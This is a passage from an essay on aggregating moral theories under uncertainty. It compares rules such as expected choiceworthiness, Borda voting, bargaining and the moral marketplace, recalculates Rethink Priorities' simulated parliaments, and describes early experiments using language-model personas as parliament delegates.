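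One proposed solution is to leave such theories off the roster. Jacob Ross suggested that it is a mistake to have more than an infinitesimal credence in a theory that would swamp all the others. MacAskill and Ord reply that zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, which would be overconfident given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe have, on some readings, defended absolutist views. They have a point. Also, if people removed theories because of their verdicts, the roster would no longer reflect what those people believe.

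MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that the same trouble arises over facts, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would also swamp ordinary calculations. They argue only that moral and factual uncertainty need the same treatment, so any solution for one will work for the other. This may be a fair defence of their position, but the verdict still depends just as much on whether someone lists the absolutist theory.

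They also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that ranks options without measuring the gaps between them, and using a Borda vote. Doug would then lie. A Borda vote limits the influence of an improbable theory, because the largest advantage the theory can give one option over another is the gap between first place and last. If all the other theories ranked one option above another, a theory with 1% of the credence could reverse that order only if there were more than a hundred options.

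#### Normalising the scores

A more general reply is to normalise all the theories' scores before averaging them. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the need for this with a trolley problem and two versions of deontology. Both versions rank every option in the same way, but one subtracts 1 point for diverting the trolley and the other subtracts 10. With six people on the track, diverting scores 5 points higher than not diverting under utilitarianism. Expected choiceworthiness therefore recommends diverting unless deontology has more than 83% of the credence if it subtracts 1 point, or more than 33% if it subtracts 10. Gustafsson thinks any choice between such scales looks arbitrary, because moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their units with those of other theories.

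Variance normalisation subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Every theory's scores then have the same spread, so multiplying a theory's original scores by ten makes no difference. For Kira, this changes the winner from the curry to the linguine. Removing Animal Welfare, the smallest view, no longer changes the verdict, but removing either of the two largest now does. The curry wins without Human Welfare, and the pie wins without Vertebrate Welfare.

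If there are only two options, normalising within that choice removes any difference in stakes between theories. Every theory's scores become +1 and −1, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over all the situations an agent is likely to face, which lets a theory count for more in choices where it sees more at stake than usual. The verdict in one situation then depends on which others are included in the average.

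The verdict also depends on options that no theory would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people, scoring −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Its presence changed many verdicts from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday widens the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than deontology's, so after normalising, the difference between one death and several becomes very small on utilitarianism. With five people on the track and the scores normalised within that single choice, diverting the trolley requires just over half of the credence to be in utilitarianism without the doomsday option, and about 89% with it.

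#### Bargaining instead

Nash bargaining doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a hundred raises the product for every possible agreement by the same factor, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, the solution is a lottery in which each option's probability equals the credence of the theory that favours it. An option favoured by a theory with 1% of the credence therefore gets a 1% chance, however high the stakes are under that theory.

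Credence can also change over a wide range without affecting a compromise. In one of their examples, option A is worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other, option C is worth 0 and 1, and option B 0.7 to both. If the disagreement point is worth nothing to either, the solution is B as long as each theory has at least 30% of the credence. Beyond that range the verdict changes gradually. With 80% of the credence in the theory that favours A, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. With the same numbers, expected choiceworthiness switches completely to A once that theory passes 70%.

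In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who worked out these advantages, found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness overall. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that compares theories by the structure of their scores, as variance normalisation does.

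### A limit on how much money can move

The moral marketplace gives a firmer guarantee. If each theory controls a share of the budget equal to its weight, and divides that share among projects in the same proportions regardless of the share's size or which other theories are seated, then removing a theory with weight w moves at most a fraction w of the money.

The proof is short. Let B be the division of the budget with every theory seated, and let B′ be the division after one theory has gone and the others have been scaled up in proportion. Let f be the way the removed theory would divide money. The other theories control 1 − w of the original budget and divide it among projects exactly as they divide the whole of B′, so

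B = wf + (1 − w)B′

and therefore

B − B′ = w(f − B′).

Removing a theory with weight w moves at most a share w of the budget. Changing f into B′ can move at most the whole budget, since both are ways of dividing it, and the change from B to B′ is w times as large. The full share w moves only if the remaining theories give nothing to the removed theory's projects. If a theory has 10% of the weight and the others already give half their money to its favourite charity, removing it moves 5% of the budget. Likewise, moving 5 percentage points of credence from one theory to another redirects at most 5% of the money.

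Winner-take-all rules have no such limit. If theories with 49.6% of the credence favour deworming pills and theories with 50.4% favour soup kitchens, My Favourite Option gives the whole fortune to soup kitchens. Removing a theory with 1% credence from the soup kitchen side puts deworming ahead by 49.6 to 49.4 before rescaling, so deworming receives everything. Under the moral marketplace, the same removal would move about half of one per cent of the fortune.

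Contracts between the theories also remove the guarantee. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is divided equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, and the two representatives agree to spend the whole budget on malaria nets. If Jane gives up anti-natalism, there is no longer a deal to make, and the whole budget moves to the fertility charity. In the marketplace without contracts, giving up anti-natalism would have moved only half the budget, from contraception to fertility.

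Limiting how much a verdict changes does not show that the verdict is good. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded quarry with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Fully blocking one shaft with bricks saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. A person has equal credence in a view that values all these animals alike and one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Dividing the bricks between the shafts in proportion to credence would kill every animal, the worst outcome on both views. Some choices cannot be divided. In a trolley case where one theory requires pushing a man named George onto the track and another forbids it, Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that dangling George's legs over the track would not partly satisfy either theory.

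Maximin is at the opposite extreme from the marketplace because it ignores weights. On the invented scores, Kira orders the curry whether her credence in Animal Welfare is 10% or one in a million, but she orders the linguine if she removes the view completely. Reweighting the theories therefore cannot change a maximin verdict, but adding one can. Since almost any moral claim deserves some credence, whoever draws up the list has to decide how improbable a theory must be before it is left out. Expected choiceworthiness is less extreme, since a theory with finite stakes loses its influence as its credence approaches zero.

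### When one theory becomes several

Splitting a theory doesn't change a person's beliefs about the choice in front of her, so it is hard to defend a verdict that changes when a theory is split. My Favourite Theory is the rule most vulnerable to this problem. Newberry and Ord give the example of a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If she divides utilitarianism into ten equally plausible varieties, each has 9% and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She may then have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong, even when she has an alternative she is 90% sure is permissible.

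A defender of My Favourite Theory has to say when two theories count as one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person deciding is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and Ord argue that this makes the problem worse, because theories that differ even in a rare case must then count separately. They describe Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one that is shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. She is unsure how much extra weight to give, so her credence in prioritarianism is split evenly among 98 versions, with 1% in each. These versions all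 favour the equal distribution here and disagree only in a few unusual cases. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, utilitarianism is her favourite theory and she should choose the unequal distribution, though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for other reasons, but he still rejects this objection. He says it needs one of two assumptions. One is My Favourite Option, the rule that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. That rule can lead a person through a series of exchanges to something worse than she started with, as an example from MacAskill and Ord themselves shows. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories. From best to worst, the first ranks her four options A, A′, C, B, the second ranks them C, B, A, A′, and the third ranks them B, A, A′, C. Under My Favourite Option, Ursula swaps A for B,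 B for C, and then C for A′, because two of the three theories favour each exchange. She ends up with A′, which all three theories rank below A.

Alternatively, the objection might depend on the assumption that the 98 versions belong together. In that case, Gustafsson argues, there must be a better principle for grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. This is a fair point, but a defender would still have to find the principle. Gustafsson adds that any bias in the rule against theories with an arbitrary element, such as an exact weight for the worse off, may be justified because arbitrariness is a defect. However, Tracy's 98% credence already reflects any such defect, so the bias would penalise prioritarianism for it twice.

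Most other rules avoid the problem because they add up the credence behind each option or average the scores. Two utilitarian theories with 30% each then contribute as much as one with 60%, as long as they agree about the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. Nash bargaining also has it when credences appear as exponents, because multiplying xᵃ by xᵇ gives xᵃ⁺ᵇ. The ordinary Nash product has no exponents, so a theory would gain influence each time someone listed another copy of it.

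Under some voting rules, splitting a theory strengthens it. Ecoffet and Lehman consider a case with 40% credence in deontology, which opposes diverting the trolley, and 60% in utilitarianism, which favours it. Each theory gets a voting budget equal to its credence. Under quadratic voting, the strength of a vote is the square root of the budget used on it. With only one decision to make, each theory uses its whole budget.

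| Roster | Strength of vote for doing nothing | Strength of vote for switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology 40%, utilitarianism 60% | √0.4 ≈ 0.63 | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 | Switch, with 55% |
| Two deontological theories at 20% each, utilitarianism 60% | 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 | Do nothing, with 54% |

The two deontological theories agree about the trolley, so only the number of theories on the list has changed. Because the budget a vote uses up grows with the square of its strength, dividing one budget into n equal parts multiplies the total strength of the votes by the square root of n. A theory with only 10% of the credence could outvote a united opponent with 90% if someone divided it into ten varieties. Splitting has the opposite effect under My Favourite Theory, where ten varieties of utilitarianism lost to egoism because that rule compares theories one at a time.

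Ecoffet and Lehman present the reversal as a reason not to divide the budget in this way. In their experiments, they give every theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence after it casts them. The two small deontological theories then have 20% of the influence each, which adds up to the original 40%, and the parliament still diverts the trolley. Both schemes arguably give each theory a say in proportion to its credence, so this principle alone does not protect a parliament from the effects of splitting.

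Some rules give the same verdict after a theory is split, but only when the variants agree about the decision. Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare are two variants of a utilitarianism that counts animals, and they disagree about clams. If Kira had never separated them, she would have a single view with 40% of her credence. Under My Favourite Option, the linguine would have 60% if that view ignored clams, and the curry would have 60% if it counted them. Separating the variants records her uncertainty about whether clams count, which a single view would hide.

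The table compares the rules, assuming in the last column that the variants agree about the choice.

| Rule | Dropping a theory | Reweighting | Splitting a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Matters only if the theory has the most credence | Verdict can jump when another theory takes the lead | Can make a rival theory the favourite |
| My Favourite Option | Can reverse the verdict if the theory's weight exceeds the winner's lead | Verdict jumps when the lead disappears | No effect |
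| Borda vote | Can reverse the verdict, but the number of options limits a small theory's influence | Verdict jumps at a threshold set by the rankings | No effect |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Can reverse the verdict at a tiny weight if the stakes are high enough | Verdict jumps at the flip threshold | No effect |
| Expected choiceworthiness with normalised variance | Can reverse the verdict, but a theory gains nothing from larger units | Verdict jumps at a threshold that depends on which options are listed | No effect |
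| Maximin | Can reverse the verdict at any weight | No effect while the weight stays above zero | No effect |
| Moral marketplace without contracts | Moves at most the theory's own share of the budget | Moves at most the share that changes hands | No effect |
| Nash bargaining with credences as exponents | Can end a compromise and move more than the theory's share | Often no effect within a range, then a gradual change | No effect |
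| Quadratic voting with divided budgets | Can reverse the verdict | Verdict jumps at a threshold | Strengthens the theory |

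## What simulated parliaments show when their membership changes

Kira's dinner has four views and a handful of invented scores, so its verdicts may depend heavily on those choices. Rethink Priorities has used its software to build larger parliaments that divide charitable and public health budgets. Its published results mostly compare aggregation rules while the members stay the same. But for two of the parliaments, the published numbers are detailed enough for anyone to add or remove members and calculate the new result.

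### How the software scores a project

Each delegate in the software represents a worldview, which is a set of weights for how much various things matter, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The weights are grouped into dimensions. One dimension might cover who benefits, with separate weights for humans, birds and mammals, fish, and invertebrates. Rethink Priorities' Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and it gives weight to justice but not to pleasure.

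The user describes each project in matching terms, by entering the share of its benefits that falls into each category. A project also has a scale, which is how much good it would do according to someone who gave full weight to all its effects. To score a project for a worldview, the software multiplies each share by the corresponding weight and adds up the results within each dimension. It then multiplies the totals for all the dimensions together, and multiplies the product by the scale:

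score = scale × (sum of share × weight on dimension 1) × (sum of share × weight on dimension 2) × …

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues apply this method to a local government's COVID-19 budget in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. In one of their worldviews, Social Engineer, the goal is to transform healthcare systems for the benefit of future societies. Future people have a weight of 1 and present people have a weight of 0.25. Research on a better vaccine brings 90% of its benefits to future people, so its total on that dimension is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. Its totals on the other five dimensions are 0.55, 0.739, 0.92, 1 and 1, and the product of all six is 0.346. A campaign to persuade people to take existing vaccines, which helps only present people and leaves the healthcare system as it is, scores 0.016.

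A worldview's scores shrink each time it discounts something, because the totals are usually below 1. Clatterbuck and colleagues' Utilitarian gives full weight to everything on four of the six dimensions, and its lowest score for any COVID project is 0.246. Redress, a worldview that tries to make up for past injustices in healthcare, discounts something on five dimensions, and its highest score is 0.097. A worldview with many specific priorities can therefore have little influence under a rule that adds up scores, even if it has as many delegates as the others.

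The software also assumes by default that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last. Rethink Priorities models this with square roots, so four times the money does twice the good. Without this assumption, maximising expected choiceworthiness would put the whole budget into one project. With it, the method gives each project a share proportional to the square of its average score, so a project that scores twice as high as another gets four times as much money.

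### The effective altruism parliament

Rethink Priorities based one parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, which asked people which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarian consequentialism, 12% another form of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology and 9.5% something else. Rethink Priorities gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. A quarter of these were negative utilitarians, who value the removal of suffering but not the creation of pleasure.

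The delegates divided a budget among nine projects, three each for global health and development, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured preventing catastrophes, since the most common worldviews give weight to future people and favour large-scale projects. Expected choiceworthiness gave the money to shrimp welfare and AI safety, which both have very high stakes on some worldviews. Ranked choice voting gave all of it to shrimp welfare. Approval voting produced a mixture with something for every delegate, though standard global health projects got surprisingly little. The moral marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money most widely.

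Rethink Priorities kept the same roster throughout this comparison, so these differences do not show that the rule matters more than the roster. The survey also left much to the developers' judgment. It did not establish how many utilitarians were averse to risk or cared only about existing people, and the developers gave egalitarianism a large number of seats to represent people who focus on animals. A different reading of the survey would have produced a different parliament, and perhaps different budgets.

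Rethink Priorities varied the facts about the projects being judged. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the Cassandra Fund, a project to raise public awareness of existential threats, did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When its scale was multiplied by ten, it was favoured under the first two rules but not under approval voting. With a large enough scale, an arts charity can rank first on every worldview except negative utilitarianism. These trials support the claim that facts can matter a great deal, but they did not vary which worldviews had seats.

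### A COVID budget with six worldviews

The healthcare parliament allows a better test, because Clatterbuck and colleagues publish every weight and share they used. Besides Social Engineer, Utilitarian and Redress, it includes Rule of Rescue, which puts people in immediate danger first; Capabilities, which aims to give every individual the freedom and resources to flourish; and Libertarian, which favors letting people make their own healthcare decisions. The delegates consider air filters for schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antiviral drugs for severe cases, vaccine research and vaccine outreach.

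When each worldview has one sixth of the seats and returns do not diminish, expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to vaccine research. Outreach wins the Borda vote because every worldview ranks it fairly high. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that outreach also wins under ranked choice voting. Approval voting splits the money between the two vaccine projects, though only half the delegates approve of that split. Maximin spreads the money very evenly. My Favourite Theory gives no answer because no worldview has more seats than the others.

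Under the moral marketplace, four projects get money and the mask mandates get none, because no worldview ranks mandates first. Clatterbuck and colleagues say the reason is that no worldview finds much value in mandates, but in their own figures the Utilitarian worldview gives mandates a high score and ranks them second.

Clatterbuck and colleagues then added more Social Engineers and Utilitarians, and nearly all the rules came to favour vaccine research. The bargaining rules shifted less, since the other worldviews still controlled part of the budget. The paper doesn't give the number of extra delegates, but its appendices contain enough information to calculate how many would change the result of a Borda vote. With four points for a first place and none for a last place, outreach starts with 17 points and research with 11. One extra delegate from each of the two worldviews narrows outreach's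 lead to 21 to 19. Two extra from each put research ahead by 27 to 25, with the two worldviews holding 60% of the seats. In the marketplace, the same four delegates would raise research's share of the money from a third to 60%.

### Removing one worldview at a time

Clatterbuck and colleagues did not publish a leave-one-out test, so the scores and verdicts that follow are new calculations. They apply the scoring formula to the weights and shares in the paper's appendices, with equal scale for all projects.

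| Worldview | Air filters | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.310 | 0.002 | 0.059 |
| Capabilities | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Utilitarian | 0.246 | 0.608 | 0.300 | 0.665 | 0.591 |
| Libertarian | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.206 |
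| Redress | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Total | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

Research has the highest total score and outreach wins the Borda vote by 17 points to 12 for air filters, both as in the paper. Under maximin, however, these scores would put about 64% of the money into outreach instead of spreading it evenly as the paper reports, so the software may treat the scores differently under that rule. The appendix's shares for antivirals add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but correcting them would not change any winner in the leave-one-out test.

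Removing Social Engineer changes the verdict of expected choiceworthiness. Outreach then leads with 1.19, and research falls to 0.99, slightly behind mask mandates. Removing any one of the other five theories leaves research in first place. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute research's win to strong support from both Social Engineer and Utilitarian, but Social Engineer favors research over outreach by 0.330, compared with only 0.074 for Utilitarian. Utilitarian gives research the highest score in the table but also scores outreach highly. Without Utilitarian, research still wins with 0.68, followed by air filters with 0.64.

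By the threshold formula in the previous section, research stays ahead of outreach as long as Social Engineer has at least about 10.7% of the seats, and it currently has 16.7%. A committee that gave it one seat in ten would therefore fund outreach. Most other worldviews would need many more seats to change the verdict. Libertarian would need more than about 26% to put outreach first, and Rule of Rescue more than about 34% to put antivirals first. Capabilities would need about 49% to put air filters first. The exception is Utilitarian, because research wins whatever share of the seats it has.

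Outreach wins under Borda whichever single worldview is removed, though its lead is smallest, at two points, when Libertarian or Redress is removed. Under ranked choice voting, removing either of those two can change the winner. Once mask mandates are eliminated, outreach ties for last place with two other projects, and a tie-break that has nothing to do with ethics decides which one is eliminated next. If one of the other two is eliminated, outreach wins. If outreach is eliminated, research wins in the parliament without Libertarian, and air filters win in the parliament without Redress.

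Removing two of the six worldviews gives 15 possible parliaments of four. Under expected choiceworthiness, research still wins in all but the five parliaments without Social Engineer. If Libertarian is also missing, mask mandates win, although no worldview in the original parliament ranks them first. The Borda winner changes outright only when the parliament loses both Libertarian and Redress, the only worldviews that rank outreach first.

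#### The other two budgets

Borda's stability might come from the rule itself or from the particular COVID projects. Clatterbuck and colleagues also apply the same six worldviews to two other problems. In the first, a government wants to improve maternal health, with options including emergency obstetric facilities, family planning education and a campaign against child marriage. In the second, a philanthropic organisation chooses among global health charities that provide malaria treatment for adults, malaria prevention for children, vaccine research, health infrastructure or cash payments. The same calculation gives the results below.

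| Budget and rule | Winner with all six | Removals that change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| COVID, expected choiceworthiness | vaccine research | Social Engineer (to outreach) |
| COVID, Borda vote | vaccine outreach | none |
| Maternal health, expected choiceworthiness | emergency obstetrics | Utilitarian (to child marriage) |
| Maternal health, Borda vote | child marriage | Social Engineer or Capabilities (to obstetrics), Redress (to family planning) |
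| Global health, expected choiceworthiness | adult malaria treatment | Rule of Rescue, Libertarian or Redress (to infrastructure), Utilitarian (to child malaria prevention) |
| Global health, Borda vote | adult malaria treatment | none, but without Utilitarian or Libertarian it ties with child malaria prevention |

Removing one worldview can change the winner of a Borda vote. In the maternal health case, the campaign against child marriage wins by a single point, and half of the possible removals overturn that result. Across the three problems, removing one worldview changes the winner in 6 of 18 cases under expected choiceworthiness and in 3 of 18 under the Borda vote, with two further ties. No worldview's removal changes the verdict in all three problems. Under expected choiceworthiness, removing Social Engineer changes the COVID verdict but neither of the other two.

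Switching between these two rules with all six worldviews seated changes the winner in two of the three problems. This gives some support to Rethink Priorities' view that the choice of rule matters at least as much as the choice of theories. But the comparison covers only two rules and three problems, and removing one worldview out of six is a modest change. Replacing half the parliament could make the choice of theories look more important.

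#### When the money can be divided

These changes look much smaller when projects share the budget. With the software's default square-root returns, expected choiceworthiness gives about 31% of the COVID money to research and 25% to outreach. Without Social Engineer, those shares become 21% and 30%. Outreach still overtakes research, but only about 12% of the budget moves. Rethink Priorities assumed diminishing returns when it said that changes in this parliament's membership altered its decisions "perhaps less dramatically than expected". By the same calculation, adding two more Social Engineers and two more Utilitarians would raise the vaccine projects' combined share only from 56% to 63%.

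In the marketplace, removing any one worldview moves between 13% and 17% of the COVID budget, even without diminishing returns. This is consistent with the limit in the previous section, since each worldview controls about 17% of the money. Nash bargaining in the software usually produces results similar to the marketplace's. Rethink Priorities reports that bargains happen only occasionally, because every party has to gain and a compromise project generally has to be more than half as good as each party's favourite. The software also cannot represent deals made over time, so its bargaining results are a poor test of Newberry and Ord's parliament.

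### How the scores affect who is pivotal

Social Engineer's power over the COVID verdict depends on the size of its scores. If the scores of all six worldviews are rescaled so that each gives its favourite project 1 and its least favourite 0, outreach beats research by 3.56 to 2.64. Removing Social Engineer then no longer changes the verdict, but removing Redress makes research win by 2.64 to 2.56.

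Redress had almost no influence under the original scores, because its best and worst projects differ by only 0.048. Utilitarian has a larger gap between research and outreach, even though both are among its top three projects. Rescaling raises Redress's support for outreach over research from 0.048 to 1. A leave-one-out test would therefore identify Social Engineer as the decisive member under the original scores and Redress under the rescaled ones, although rescaling doesn't change how any worldview ranks the projects.

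Outreach also ranks first under variance normalisation. Removing any one theory does not change that, though research and outreach are almost level without Redress. The software also displays rescaled scores. For a total welfarist, Rethink Priorities lists a project called Lawyers for Chickens at 137.42, rescaled to 1.00, and a pandemic project at 113.46, rescaled to 0.83. The healthcare paper evidently used the original scores to calculate expected choiceworthiness, since the rescaled ones would not have selected research.

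The result also depends on the software's multiplying the totals for the six dimensions. If it added them, outreach would win under expected choiceworthiness, with mask mandates close behind. Under multiplication, doing badly on one dimension sharply lowers a project's score, whereas under addition, better results on other dimensions can compensate. Outreach does very badly with Social Engineer on time and systemic change, so multiplication reduces its score there to almost nothing. The description of that worldview doesn't show which method represents it better.

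#### What the healthcare figures leave out

Clatterbuck and colleagues invented the six worldviews to illustrate their method, so nobody knows how many real patients or doctors hold them. They suggest several ways to find out people's values, including asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, but are unsure which would work best. They also propose checking whether bioethicists agree on what each worldview recommends. Without such checks, the leave-one-out test shows how the calculated results change when a worldview is removed, but a real committee might behave differently.

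The equal scale is a more obvious simplification. It assumes every project would do the same amount of good for someone who valued all its effects, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call unrealistic but useful for isolating moral disagreement. In the COVID case, raising the scale of outreach by 11% would change the verdict of expected choiceworthiness without removing any member. Estimates of what a vaccine research programme will achieve could easily be wrong by much more than that. The Borda vote is less sensitive, because research would need a scale about 62% higher to win it.

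Rethink Priorities is more cautious about the parliament in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, which divides money among projects for recruiting people to effective altruism. The projects again have similar scales, and the results are "quite sensitive" to changes in those scales. Lacking reliable data, Rethink Priorities does not endorse the model's conclusions. The same caution seems appropriate for the healthcare verdicts, at least those that rest on small differences in total scores.

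The software also represents deontology poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that many worldviews absolutely prohibit certain acts, such as violations of rights, and that subtracting value from a project doesn't capture a prohibition. For example, mask mandates have a share of −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for general wellbeing. The Libertarian worldview gives these weights of 1 and 0.2, so the mandates' total score is −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04. Even under the worldview least favorable to mandates, then, funding them scores slightly better than leaving the money unspent. A libertarian who thinks that mandates violate people's rights would presumably vote against funding them at all.

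Clatterbuck and colleagues think there are promising ways to express deontological theories as utilities. Rethink Priorities adds that deontologists might behave differently in a parliament, because they may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it produces. Seating a worldview called Kantian therefore doesn't guarantee that the parliament reflects what Kantians believe. A leave-one-out test can also underestimate a prohibition's importance when the prohibition is represented as a low score, because removing the delegate who gives that score may not change the verdict, even if removing a veto would have.

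### How much influence a minority has

The healthcare test starts with equal seats. Another parliament shows more clearly what a small group can achieve under each rule. It divides money among four charities using moral weights from GiveWell, which recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness. These weights put different benefits on one scale. For example, GiveWell values preventing the death of a child aged five to nine as much as doubling one person's consumption for 134 years.

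Rethink Priorities explains that GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages already combine donors' answers (60%), a measure based on years of life lost (30%) and one researcher's 2018 weights (10%). A survey of people similar to those the charities help found that a sizeable proportion valued saving lives far more than raising incomes. Some of them put saving lives ahead of any sum of money. There are reasons to doubt that these answers reflect consistent preferences. But if they do, taking the median would give this group very little influence, while expected choiceworthiness, maximin or approval voting could give it much more.

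The four charities provide malaria drugs for children, treatment for club foot, contraception, and, in the case of Heifer International, farm animals for poor families. GiveWell's own weights exclude animals. Rethink Priorities created a second worldview that also includes the suffering of farmed animals, which lowers Heifer's score from 826 to 366 and moves it from third place to last. Under a third worldview, with ten times GiveWell's weight on increases in income, Heifer scores 8,183, more than twice the score of any other charity.

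If all delegates use GiveWell's weights, expected choiceworthiness with diminishing returns gives Heifer about 18% of the money. Rethink Priorities then added an equal number of delegates who count farmed animals. Heifer's share fell under all three methods tested, and the published scores imply that it fell to about 11% under both expected choiceworthiness and the marketplace, and to about 5% under maximin.

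However, giving worldviews equal numbers of delegates doesn't test the effect of a small minority. The table shows what the same scores imply if 90% of the delegates keep GiveWell's weights and 10% hold a different worldview. These figures are calculated from the published scores, and Rethink Priorities does not report them.

| Worldview of the other 10% | Heifer's share under expected choiceworthiness | Under the marketplace | Under maximin |
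|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights, like everyone else | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Counts farmed animals | 17% | 17% | 5% |
| Values income ten times as highly | 36% | 24% | 18% |

The delegates who count animals have little effect under the first two rules but complete control under maximin. They score every charity lower than GiveWell's weights do, so they are always the less satisfied side, and maximin adopts their ideal allocation. The delegates who favour income score every charity higher, which doubles Heifer's share under expected choiceworthiness but leaves them with no influence under maximin.

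Something similar happens in the healthcare parliament. With diminishing returns, maximin adopts Redress's preferred division of the COVID budget because Redress gives such low scores to everything. About 22% of the money goes to antivirals, compared with 12% under expected choiceworthiness, which fits Rethink Priorities' observation that maximin shifts money towards them. The same low scores give Redress hardly any influence under expected choiceworthiness.

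The income figures also depend on the scale of the worldview's weights. Rethink Priorities expressed a greater concern for income by multiplying its weight by ten. Dividing all the resulting weights by ten would express the same priorities, since the worldview's ranking of the charities and the ratios between their scores would stay the same. If this worldview held 10% of the delegates, the change would reduce Heifer's share under expected choiceworthiness from 36% to 20%. Under maximin, Heifer's share would rise from 18% to 74%, because the delegates who favour income would have the lowest scores. In the marketplace it would stay at 24%, because that rule doesn't compare scores between worldviews.

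## What panels of language models show when their personas change

In the healthcare parliament, removing Social Engineer changed the totals but not the scores the other five worldviews gave. Delegates who argue with each other can change their minds, so removing one may also change how the rest vote. Researchers have begun to study this using language models as delegates. The experiments so far are small, and most vary something other than which ethical theories take part.

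### An early design

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed a parliament with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. In one example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist's generator gives everyone an equal share, while the utilitarian's gives more to people who can do more for the group. The other delegates' modifiers then rewrite each answer, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total score wins.

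Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had chosen for each theory, and then asked them to score 20 more. Their squared errors were 35%, 72% and 64% lower (57.3% on average) than when the same models saw no examples and gave each answer a single overall score. This comparison favoured the parliament because a single score cannot match a different target for each theory. For the answer that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, the targets were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics.

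The researchers ran no debates and never changed the delegates, but their hand-chosen scores allow a small leave-one-out test. On whether a starving person may steal food, "no" scores 1 under deontology and 0.2 and 0.6 under the other two theories, while "yes" scores 0, 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, "no" wins by 1.8 to 1.2. Without deontology, "yes" wins by 1.2 to 0.8. Removing either of the other theories leaves "no" the winner.

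### Two debates about ventilators

Zohny's software, called ADEPT, does run debates. In its test scenario, hospitals in an English region expect 58 adults to need ventilators within 72 hours but have only 32 machines. A panel must recommend one of four policies:

- Dynamic prognosis gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term. A committee reassesses them every 48 hours and may give a ventilator to someone else if a patient's condition has worsened too far.
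- The lottery policy ranks patients by the same prognosis score and draws lots only if some of them tie for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health workers get an extra ticket.
- One-shot allocation also uses the initial prognosis, but patients keep their ventilators unless treatment becomes futile.
- The essential-worker policy works like dynamic prognosis but adds a point to the scores of health and infrastructure workers.

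OpenAI's o3 model played all six members of each panel. Each persona had a file setting out its principles, typical questions, criteria for deciding and forbidden lines of argument. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and then cast secret ballots. For the second debate, Zohny kept four personas and replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist, who emphasises relationships and vulnerability, with a deontologist and a legal adviser.

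| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not on the panel |
| Deontologist | not on the panel | One-shot allocation |
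| Legal adviser | not on the panel | Lottery |

The lottery won 4 votes to 2 in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it each time. Zohny writes in the abstract that the new membership changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but the published votes show only three changes, by the nurse, the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist.

### Where the votes came from

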